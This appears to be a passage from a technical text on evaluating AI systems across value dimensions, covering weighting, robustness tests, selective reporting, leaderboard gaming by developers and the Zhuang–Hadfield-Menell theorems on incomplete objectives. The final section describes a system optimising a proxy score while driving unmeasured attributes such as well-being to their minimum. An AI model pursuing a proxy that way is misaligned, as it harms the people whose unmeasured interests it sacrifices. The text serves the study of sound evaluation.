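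Averages have the same problem. Suppose the evaluator of A and B replaces "helpfulness" with four narrower questions, about relevance, completeness, usefulness and following instructions, and A leads by 0.4 points on each. There are now eight equally weighted dimensions, so the combined weight of honesty and fairness falls from 40 to 25 per cent. A now leads by 0.04 points overall, where B used to lead by 0.18, although neither system has changed and nobody decided to give honesty less weight.

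The remedy is to weight groups of similar dimensions first and then divide each group's weight among its members. Helpfulness would keep its fifth of the total weight however many questions it contained. The evaluator still has to decide which dimensions belong together. Correlated ratings can suggest a grouping, but ratings can also correlate because a rater's score on one dimension influences their score on another.

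The way an evaluator measures dimensions can also create unplanned groups. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 language models on how well they use financial databases to answer questions. The overall score is the unweighted mean of nine metrics. A program calculates three of them and a language model judges the other six, so the judge's scores make up 67 per cent of the weight.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. One of the nine metrics measures how rarely a model repeats an identical request, and all 13 models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on it. On the metric for logical progression, they scored between 0.26 and 0.90. Both metrics have a ninth of the weight, but only logical progression can move a model far up or down the ranking. The narrow range of scores on repetition limits that metric's influence, just as the many ties on trust, ethics and safety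 limited that dimension's influence in HUMAINE.

On a public voting site, the weights depend on what visitors ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned software and AI. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79 per cent of those, often between nearly identical replies. A ranking built from all the votes therefore gives a lot of weight to software and AI, and some to how models reply to greetings.

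### Testing the result for A and B

Four tests can show what B's 0.18-point lead depends on. The simplest, the *leave-one-out test*, recomputes the result with each dimension removed in turn.

| Dimension removed | A minus B on the other four | Leader on the removed dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.325 | A |
| Clarity | −0.275 | A |
| Politeness | −0.300 | A |
| Honesty | +0.025 | B |
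| Fairness | −0.025 | B |

B stays ahead in four of the five cases. Removing honesty puts A ahead, so an evaluator who reports B as the winner should say that the result depends on including honesty. But when either honesty or fairness is removed, the gap is only 0.025 points, and few studies have enough raters to distinguish that from a tie.

Leave-one-out tests get easier to pass as the list of dimensions gets longer. By the omission formula, removing one of five equally weighted dimensions changes the winner only if the overall winner trails on average across the other four and its lead on the removed dimension is more than four times that average deficit. With nine dimensions, the lead must be more than eight times the deficit. Removing one dimension at a time can also miss the influence of near-duplicates, because the remaining copy still affects the overall score in nearly the same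 way.

A *subset test* repeats the comparison for every possible selection of dimensions. Five dimensions give 31 non-empty subsets. When the dimensions in each subset are weighted equally, B leads in 23 subsets and A in 8. B leads in all 16 subsets that include honesty. A leads in the seven that include neither honesty nor fairness, and in the one that combines fairness with all three of A's strengths.

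B's lead in 74 per cent of subsets would mean a 74 per cent chance of being better only if every subset were equally likely to be the right one, and nobody has a reason to think so. A subset containing only politeness counts as much as the full list of five. The count also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the dimensions. If helpfulness is split into the four narrower questions above, there are 255 subsets. A leads in 139, B leads in 103, and 13 are ties. The majority has switched from B to A, although neither system's behaviour has changed.

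A *weight test* keeps all the dimensions and varies how much each one counts. As before, A leads only if honesty and fairness together have less than 25 per cent of the weight, assuming equal weights within that pair and among the other three dimensions. Without that assumption, the threshold depends on how the weight is divided within each group. The division most favourable to A puts all the weight on helpfulness and fairness, and A then leads if fairness has less than a third. The least favourable puts all the weight on clarity and honesty, and A then leads only if honesty has less than a sixth. So however the weight is divided within each group, B leads whenever honesty and fairness together have more than a third of the weight, and A leads whenever they have less than a sixth.

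This result is the most useful one for a buyer, who doesn't have to accept the evaluator's weights or choose exact ones. A buyer who thinks honesty and fairness deserve about half the weight can choose B without further calculation, but one who would give them a quarter is close to the point where the winner changes and has reason to look at the individual ratings.

A *held-out test* leaves one dimension out of the main result and checks whether the winner also leads on that dimension. The last column of the table makes this check possible. It passes for fairness, because B leads on the other four dimensions combined and also on fairness. It fails for each of the other four. B's overall lead is therefore fairly resistant to the loss of a dimension, but it is a poor guide to which system would lead on a dimension that nobody measured.

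These calculations treat the ratings as exact. To allow for chance, an evaluator can resample the raters and conversations at random, with replacement, and repeat each test on every sample. Gordienko and colleagues resampled exam questions in this way for the 3,825 cases that had a consistent ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 per cent of the samples on average, but the entire ranking stayed the same in only 75.6 per cent, so claims about the winner are often safer than claims about the whole ranking.

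### Rankings that barely changed

Researchers who test longer rankings usually report Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of systems in two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses the order of only one pair, so τ is (77 − 1) / 78, or 0.974.

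That is the lowest value Cao and colleagues found when they removed each of their nine metrics in turn. Five removals left the ranking unchanged, and the other four swapped one pair of models. They also gave the calculated and the judged metrics equal weight as groups, and replaced the mean with the median. Each of these changes swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place, whose original scores were 0.589 and 0.585. The same three models ranked highest in every test. These tests were needed to establish that the implicit weight of the judge's six metrics did no visible harm here.

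Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, reached a similar result for nine models that produced spreadsheets, slides and reports for investment bankers. An AI grader checked the work against about 150 criteria per task, each worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. The researchers tried three other scales, including one that gave every criterion one point and a steeper one of 1, 9, 25 and 100. They then tripled the weight of each of six categories of criteria in turn. Tau never fell below 0.944, which for nine models again means at most one swapped pair. GPT-5.4 always came first. Where the category weights changed the order, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 exchanged third and fourth place; their scores were close, at 53.6 and 53.2 per cent.

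A high tau means that the ranking as a whole changes little when the weights change, but it may not help someone choose between two particular systems. A bank deciding between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 would learn from these tests that their order depends on the weights. With only two systems, tau is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

The stability also holds only for the range of weights that the researchers tried. Rankings shifted substantially within single categories. Claude Opus 4.6, fourth overall, came first on client readiness and on risk and compliance, so a bank that cared only about those two categories would choose it over GPT-5.4. Tripling the weight of client readiness raised it only to third place.

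Lau and colleagues also had bankers compare these two models' work without knowing which model had produced it. Excluding ties, the bankers preferred the higher-scoring model's work 82.6 per cent of the time on accuracy, 75.9 per cent overall and 51.7 per cent on formatting. There were only 30 comparisons, but they support the benchmark's ranking on accuracy and give it almost no support on formatting.

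### Rankings that changed a great deal

In Wang's study of capability benchmarks, by contrast, hiding a random half of the benchmarks changed the top model in 92 per cent of trials and an average of 2.83 of the top five models.

The contrast with the two finance benchmarks is mostly due to the tests. Hiding half the benchmarks is a much harsher test than removing one metric in nine, because each half carries equal weight. Wang's leading models also had nearly equal scores, while Cao and colleagues compared models whose overall scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.79. A ranking looks more stable when the gaps between models are large and the test is mild, so readers need to know both to interpret a paper's claim that its ranking is "robust".

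When many models score similarly, Wang recommends reporting groups of models that the benchmarks can't reliably separate. The top 20 models on the twelve benchmarks form two such groups of ten. Reporting these groups is more honest than naming one model in the top group as the best.

Human votes give more evidence that the mix of topics affects model rankings. Jung and colleagues sorted LMArena's prompts into 53 topics and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

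Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose topics, set a weight for each and immediately see how the ranking changes. They tested it with ten practitioners and suggest that it made the rankings easier to interpret, though a study that small can't show whether the tool helps people choose better models. Topics differ from value dimensions, since a model can be honest or dishonest whether the topic is home maintenance or data processing. But an evaluator with ratings for each dimension could let readers weight honesty, fairness and warmth in the same way.

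### Why capabilities may be a poor guide to values

The stable results all come from tests of how well models perform tasks, and rankings are likely to be less stable when the dimensions are values. A stronger model tends to be better at nearly every capability, so shifting weight between capabilities often leaves the ranking unchanged. But improving a model on one value can make it worse on another, as when making models warmer made them less accurate in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Weights affect the ranking most when dimensions conflict in this way.

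People also disagree more about how to weigh values than about how to weigh professional criteria. At least four bankers worked on each task in BankerToolBench and had to agree on the criteria and their weights. In a profession with shared standards, tripling a category's weight may cover most of the disagreement that remains. No profession decides how much respect for tradition should count against candour, and reasonable people might differ by a factor of ten. An evaluation of values therefore has to produce the same winner across a much wider range of weights before anyone can call the result robust.

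Wang's unstable result doesn't transfer directly to value ratings either. The twelve benchmarks include no tests of safety or user preference, and Wang expects such tests to fit the study's mathematical model less well. Careful training might also make one system better on every value its rivals were tested on, in which case the weights would hardly matter. Evaluators have to run the tests on their own ratings, because an analogy with capabilities can't settle the question.

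Jung and colleagues found 1,158 LMArena prompts about political or historical disputes. In 81 votes that picked a winner and where at least one answer took a side, answers that took a side won 54 per cent and those that presented several views 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model, Kimi K2, ranked 16 places lower on these prompts than overall, though the sample was small. The overall ranking hides such a drop because these disputes account for less than 1 per cent of the votes.

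### Whether a few dimensions predict the rest

Evaluators who measure three or four values and then call a system "aligned" assume that those values predict the ones they didn't measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested a version of this assumption for cultural alignment, or how closely a model's expressed values match those of people in a given country. They used Hofstede's six cultural dimensions.

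The researchers randomly divided a list of countries among five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as if it were a person from each of its assigned countries. The researchers calculated each country's dimension scores and grouped countries with similar scores, first using one dimension and then adding more until they had five. They did the same with survey results from real people. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

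Groupings based on few dimensions predicted the wider pattern little better than chance, but the index rose above 0.8 with substantially more dimensions. Some of that rise may be automatic, since groupings that use mostly the same dimensions are bound to look alike. The choice of dimensions also mattered. Indulgence did the most to reinforce the expected groups of countries, and masculinity did the most to disrupt them.

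The human data showed the same result, which makes the finding more believable. Each country's simulated answers came from a single model, so differences between models could have been mistaken for differences between countries, but the human surveys don't have that flaw. The result is also less surprising in the human data, because a good list of dimensions avoids repetition. If individualism reliably predicted indulgence, Hofstede would hardly have needed both. An evaluator who removes near-duplicates to avoid giving some values hidden extra weight therefore also removes the overlap that would let a few dimensions stand in for the rest.

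This is indirect evidence about alignment evaluations. The models date from 2024 and answered survey questions about values, whereas human raters judge what a system does. Hofstede's dimensions describe cultures, and a few ratings of honesty might predict ratings of fairness better than individualism predicts indulgence. The March 2025 preprint also gives its sample as 65 countries in one place and 75 in another. Still, the evidence means that anyone who generalises from a few values to the rest needs to justify doing so, and the natural way is to test the generalisation on a held-out dimension.

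### When the answer options decide the result

Khan and colleagues also found that small changes to the questions could matter as much as the choice of dimensions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models give an option's full text instead of only its label. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so an effect of question format could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

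Their most striking example concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had made models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or in another, without the option to call the two equal. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan, and they described such preferences as deeply ingrained.

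Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pairing of the same 11 countries, in both orders and three times each. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking came mainly from the forced choice. That is a fair criticism of calling the preferences deeply ingrained, but the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no bias. A model trained to avoid offensive statements would probably choose "No preference" whether or not it leaned one way. A slight lean could still affect its answer when it has to pick, as it does in the forced choice.

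The same ambiguity affects human ratings. A tie on fairness may mean the rater saw no difference, or saw one too small to bother with. An evaluator can offer the neutral option first and then ask everyone who chose it which system they would pick if they had to. If the same system wins with and without the forced answers, the result doesn't depend on whether raters can choose a tie. If the winner changes, the evaluator should report both results and the share of raters who first chose the neutral option.

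## Choosing which dimensions to report after seeing the results

An evaluator who recomputes a result with different dimensions, weights and answer options may publish only the most flattering version. *Selective reporting* means publishing some measured dimensions and leaving out others because of their results. Suppose two developers each announce that their chatbot beats a rival on honesty, clarity and warmth. The first chose those three dimensions before collecting any ratings, while the second measured ten and picked the three on which its chatbot won. Their published tables could be identical, but the second developer's is much weaker evidence, because some of the three wins may be luck and readers don't learn about any losses on the other seven dimensions.

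Choosing dimensions before the official study begins does not guarantee a fair choice. A developer that knows from internal tests that its chatbot is warm but careless can decide in advance to measure warmth.

### How ten dimensions produce a false difference

Suppose two systems are equally good on ten dimensions, and an evaluator tests each dimension at the 5 per cent level. Each test then has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, so

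P(at least one false difference) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Half of the false differences favour each system, so the chance that a given system falsely wins at least once is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

Drug trials face the same problem when they measure several outcomes, or endpoints. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, also gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one false positive with ten independent endpoints. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who try up to ten unrelated measures until one is significant, and found false positives about 40 per cent of the time. Larger samples did not lower this rate, because they shrink both the differences that arise by chance and the difference needed for significance.

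Ratings on different dimensions usually correlate, which lowers the risk. If the differences between the systems correlate at 0.8 for every pair of dimensions, the chance of at least one false difference falls from 40 to about 17 per cent. If they correlate perfectly, it is 5 per cent, because all ten tests give the same result. But when ratings correlate, a system that wins on one dimension by chance tends to win on others too, and readers may mistake these wins for independent confirmation.

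### What a correction can and cannot repair

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With ten dimensions, each test uses a threshold of 0.5 per cent, which keeps the overall risk of any false positive at 5 per cent or less, however the ratings correlate. The Holm method is less strict. It tests the strongest result at 0.5 per cent, the next at 5/9 of a per cent, and so on until a result fails.

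Both methods require counting every test, including those not reported. If an evaluator tests ten independent dimensions, reports the best three and divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by three instead of ten, the risk of finding at least one false difference is about 15 per cent. The FDA wants companies to specify all their main and secondary endpoints in advance.

An evaluator who will call a system better only if it wins on all of honesty, fairness and helpfulness doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because luck on one dimension isn't enough. But this rule makes real improvements easier to miss. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real lead and the tests are independent, the chance of detecting all three leads is only 51 per cent.

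Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot show readers a real loss that the evaluator left out. In the invented ratings used earlier, system A led on helpfulness, clarity and politeness but trailed on honesty and fairness. With enough raters, all five differences would remain statistically significant under even the strictest correction. An evaluator who published only A's three wins would still mislead readers, even though the published figures were accurate.

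Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm lucky findings do. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* models researchers who report only their significant measures, and its conclusion, stated in the title, is fairly reassuring. Reporting this way also raises the chance of detecting a real difference. But replicating the reported results would not reveal losses on the dimensions left out. New raters would confirm that A is more polite without anyone learning that it is less honest.

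### Four changes and how to spot them

A reader can look for selective reporting by comparing four documents: the questionnaire that raters saw, the plan, the dataset and the published paper.

| Change | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a dimension | Raters scored fairness, but the paper gives no fairness result | Look for questions or data columns with no result in the paper |
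| Merging two | A loss on honesty and a win on politeness become a win on "trustworthiness" | Count the questions and the reported scores, then check whether the plan included the merger |
| Promoting a secondary dimension | The plan names safety as the main result, but the abstract leads with warmth | Compare the plan's main result with the paper's title and abstract |
| Redefining a dimension | Honesty changes from an average rating to the share of answers rated 4 or 5 | Recalculate the planned score from the dataset |

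If an evaluator gives a dimension more prominence after seeing the results, readers will find this almost impossible to spot without a plan written beforehand, because every dimension may still appear somewhere in the paper. A dropped dimension is easier to spot if the evaluator publishes the full questionnaire, which shows every question asked even if the released dataset leaves some of the answers out.

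A mismatch does not prove bias. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* that whether it reflects bias depends on when and why the researchers made the change, whether they disclosed it, and how it relates to the results. The HUMAINE researchers, for example, merged 30 items into four dimensions after a pilot but before the main study, so they could not have done it to suit the main study's rankings.

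Merging dimensions can hide a loss on the most important one. The FDA warns that a combined endpoint can look favourable even when a drug worsens the most important outcome in it. In one kidney trial, the main endpoint combined death, kidney failure and a doubling of blood creatinine, which is a sign of poor kidney function. Creatinine doubling made up 52 per cent of the first events counted, and deaths made up 29 per cent. Readers therefore need the separate results as well.

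Redefining a dimension can change a result even if the dimension's name stays the same. Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, reanalysed a trial of two blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. They defined the outcome, "further bleeding", in eight ways, varying whether it included bleeding that had never stopped, whether doctors had to see the blood directly, and whether counting ended at discharge or after 28 days. Depending on the definition, the odds of further bleeding under the more restrictive policy ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 times those under the liberal one, and five of the eight results were statistically significant.

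This was one trial, and Kahan and Jairath did not accuse anyone of picking a definition to suit the results. But "honesty" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as "further bleeding". An evaluator has to decide whether an evasive answer counts as dishonest and whether to offer a neutral option. In the test by Khan and colleagues, offering a neutral option was enough to remove GPT-4o's apparent ranking of countries.

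### How often medical researchers switch outcomes

Medicine has direct evidence because researchers are supposed to register a trial's outcomes publicly before it starts. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. For each trial, they found the protocol or registry entry that predated it, listed the planned outcomes, and searched the paper and its appendices for each one, which took one to seven hours per trial. They accepted any change the paper declared, without judging the reason.

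Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies, though not all were serious. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes, the ones meant to decide whether a treatment works, and 55 per cent of the secondary outcomes. They left out 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes altogether and added 365 outcomes without labelling them as new.

Larger samples give lower but still substantial rates. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines results from 89 articles and estimates that 29 to 37 per cent of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50 to 75 per cent in a secondary one. These figures include some changes that researchers disclosed, but disclosure seems to be uncommon. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found changed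 primary outcomes in 104 of 212 trials, with a justification reported for 16 of the 104. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 of 101 trials had changed a primary outcome, and none of these changes was disclosed.

How often the changes favour significant results varies between studies. Prieto and colleagues cite one study in which 19 of 23 assessable changes did, and another in which 54 of 82 did. Among the colorectal cancer trials, only 6 of 16 did. Some changes are therefore probably careless or sensible revisions, which is why disclosing them matters.

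The COMPare team also sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters; the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies from 20 teams of trial authors. One team wrote that missing outcomes "will be presented in a later publication" and that its paper had said so, but the COMPare researchers could find no such statement. Another said that registries often lack space for details of secondary outcomes, although they set no such limit. Others replied that they had not meant to manipulate the findings, or that the main results were unlikely to change.

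Some of the replies have more merit. One team had settled on its outcomes after the trial began but before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. A team that doesn't know who received what can hardly pick the outcomes that favour its drug, so this is a good answer to a charge of bias, but the team should still have told readers about the change. Another team objected to counting each follow-up date as a separate outcome, which gave its trial 21 undeclared ones. The counting rule affects the total of 365, but not the finding that many planned outcomes were missing.

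These rates can't be applied to AI evaluations, which have different rules and incentives, but they show that a public register doesn't prevent switching, even in leading journals.

### The nearest evidence from AI

The best-known AI case of selective reporting involves model versions rather than value dimensions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site.

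Picking the highest score among several versions of a model exaggerates its quality even if the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

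LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error around 1,052 and 1,069 overlap, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in a simulation of the effect. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. It also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and promised to label some scores "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release.

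The operators are right about the simulation, and the paper reports the simulation's results inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. But the overlapping margins of error don't resolve the complaint, because picking the highest score takes advantage of this kind of chance variation. The margins in the test were about 21 points either way, so two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. The gain would be smaller with more votes per version, as the operators say.

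New votes correct a lucky score, but they don't reveal the scores of the versions the developer withheld. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first reply ignored this problem. He said the missing scores would help people judge how well companies build useful models.

The choice of prompt can also change a model's rank. Benchmarks usually report one score per task from a single prompt. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) instead tried about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 tasks. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or group it by meaning. Any of the six could come first if it had its best prompts and its rivals had their worst.

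That is an upper limit, since developers who submit a model to a public benchmark don't control their rivals' prompts. The changes were smaller when one model had its best prompts and the others kept the defaults. For example, one model rose from fifth place to third. Most models' reported scores were also above the middle of the range for their prompts, which could happen without any intention to cheat if developers report the prompt that worked best. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, in human voting, extra votes on the kinds of prompts a model handles well can also raise its rank.

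All of these studies concern model versions, prompts or votes, so they don't measure how often evaluators drop or redefine a value dimension after seeing the scores. Selecting dimensions is also more limited in one respect, because every system is rated on the same dimensions and one that trails on all of them can't come first under any selection or weighting. But few systems trail on every dimension, and an evaluator who measures ten can often find one on which a favoured system leads.

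### What preregistration can do

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan of the dimensions and analysis before seeing the data. For a human evaluation, the plan should give the exact questions, the main dimension or composite score, the weights, the treatment of ties, and the rules for merging dimensions or excluding raters. If the plan lists only "honesty", the evaluator could still try several definitions of it. Stefan and Schönbrodt warn that a single undefined step can allow selective reporting, and suggest registering the full analysis code.

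A plan's registration date also doesn't guarantee that researchers wrote the plan without knowing the results. In the colorectal cancer sample, researchers had registered 49 of the 101 trials retrospectively. AI developers could easily do something similar, because they can run a model judge on the planned questions in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. One precaution is to have someone outside the company write the final prompts after registration.

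Another option is a *registered report*, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This removes much of the incentive to hide unfavorable ones, and reviewers can point out missing definitions. The process is slow, though, so a developer may have replaced the model by the time the paper appears.

Someone also has to compare the plan with the paper. *Discrepancy review* tests the feasibility of assigning one peer reviewer to do this. Sending peer reviewers the details of a study's registration may not be enough, since doing so did not reduce discrepancies in a trial described in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*.

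Preregistration doesn't improve a poor choice of dimensions. A developer can register politeness and clarity, report both faithfully and never measure honesty.

### Room for unexpected findings

A strict plan would do harm if it stopped evaluators from reporting unexpected findings. Suppose the health service's patients often comment that chatbot B makes them feel rushed, which none of the five planned dimensions covers. The evaluator should report this and label it *exploratory*, meaning the idea came from the data. The COMPare researchers did the same when they added two outcomes to their own study and stated that neither was in the original protocol.

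The FDA doesn't require corrections for exploratory endpoints, because researchers generally don't use them to support conclusions. Researchers can use them to decide what to test next. The health service could write a question about feeling rushed, register it, and put it to new patients. If B does worse again, the service can report that as a finding, alongside the results on the original five dimensions.

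## Training or releasing a model on the measured dimensions

When an evaluator leaves a dimension out of a published comparison, readers may choose the wrong system, but the systems stay the same. A developer who trains a model on the same scores, or uses them to choose which version to release, changes what people use. The scores then act as a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that stands in for what people care about but covers only part of it.

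Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score covers only warmth and clarity, training doesn't penalize inaccuracy, so a change that makes answers warmer but less accurate counts as an improvement.

Choosing which finished version to release can have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the warmest. If warmth and accuracy correlate at −0.3 across versions, the released version will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations less accurate than the average version. (If warmth is normally distributed, the warmest of 20 versions is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56.) With only two versions, the expected loss is 0.17 standard deviations. The omission formula treats the gap on a missing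 dimension as fixed, but here the gap grows with the number of versions the developer chooses from.

### When an incomplete objective must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which pursuing an incomplete objective always ends badly. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot, which stands for any AI system, pursues an objective that covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They make four main assumptions:

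- The person's utility U(s) depends on the state of the world s, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once resources run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ.
- The robot's proxy score rises with each of the J attributes and ignores the others. The robot keeps raising it towards the highest possible value, or without limit if there is none.

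Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state s*, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum, so s*ₖ = bₖ. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, so it would not have settled. The person may still be better off, because they may gain more from the measured attributes than they lose on the others.

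The second theorem gives the condition for serious harm. The set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

contains every possible state with a utility of at least u. The theorem concerns whether this set is compact, meaning that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. It is compact for every u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if bₖ is below B, the robot eventually pushes utility down to u or lower. Loosely, if changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the loss has no limit.

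The proof first uses compactness to show that, among the possible states with a utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can increase its proxy score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a measured one. The new state's utility must be below u, since no possible state with a utility of at least u scores higher than the old one. A robot that keeps improving its score therefore ends up in states that the person would reject.

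Two invented cases illustrate the condition. Suppose a chatbot's warmth and honesty can add up to at most 10, and training rewards only warmth. If utility is simply warmth plus honesty, each point of honesty lost pays for a point of warmth, so utility ends at 10 however far honesty falls. The acceptable states stretch to infinity, and the condition fails. Now suppose that the harm from lacking either quality doubles with each point lost:

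U = −2^(−warmth) − 2^(−honesty)

Utility ends at about −1 if honesty can't fall below 0, and at about −1,024 if honesty can fall to −10. A minimum standard for honesty would set such a limit, but a developer can enforce it only by measuring honesty.

### Four attributes, two of them measured

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure.

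Suppose every attribute has a floor of 0 and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6). The table shows one route it could take.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest utility | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Utility back to its starting level | 6.7 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
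| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first and then falls because the limit counts the square of each attribute. Raising an attribute from 6 to 7 uses 13 units of the limit (49 − 36), while lowering one from 1 to 0 frees only one. The system therefore gives up more and more diversity and well-being for smaller and smaller gains in revenue and engagement.

Someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress from 6 to 14.1. By the time utility has dropped back to 18, the proxy has made about 90 per cent of its total gain. Utility falls by almost 4 more points during the last tenth of that gain.

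Whether utility falls also depends on the starting point. A system that began at (2, 2, 2, 2) would end in the same final state, but its utility would rise from 8 to 14.1. The floor of 0 keeps the loss modest, so the example shows that optimizing a proxy can do harm, but it doesn't show the unlimited loss of the second theorem.

### Stopping, updating and other replies

These results depend on strong optimisation and real trade-offs. A developer who stopped at the third row of the table would have the best possible outcome, despite ignoring half of the attributes. A developer who can improve a model on many qualities at once is in the position of the first row, with resources to spare. The theorems don't show how close today's chatbots are to the point where improving one quality worsens another, though Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer, less accurate models suggest that some pairs of qualities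 already conflict.

Updating the proxy helps as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or how much utility changes per unit of limited resources spent on it. In the example this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.167 for revenue and engagement and 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to reward the first two. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point diversity and well-being are worth more, and the original choice of attributes becomes the wrong one.

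Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps rewarding the J most sensitive attributes, and stops or changes the proxy in time, gets steady improvement. The proof requires that the robot never wastes resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to stop the robot from affecting the omitted attributes. In the example, the process would then end at the second row, with a utility of 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, but only if both sets of assumptions hold.

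To update a proxy in time, a developer has to track the attributes it omits, because a developer who doesn't measure diversity, for example, can't notice that it has become more valuable than revenue. One practical way to track them is to keep a held-out dimension, which raters score at every stage of training but which is never included in the training score.

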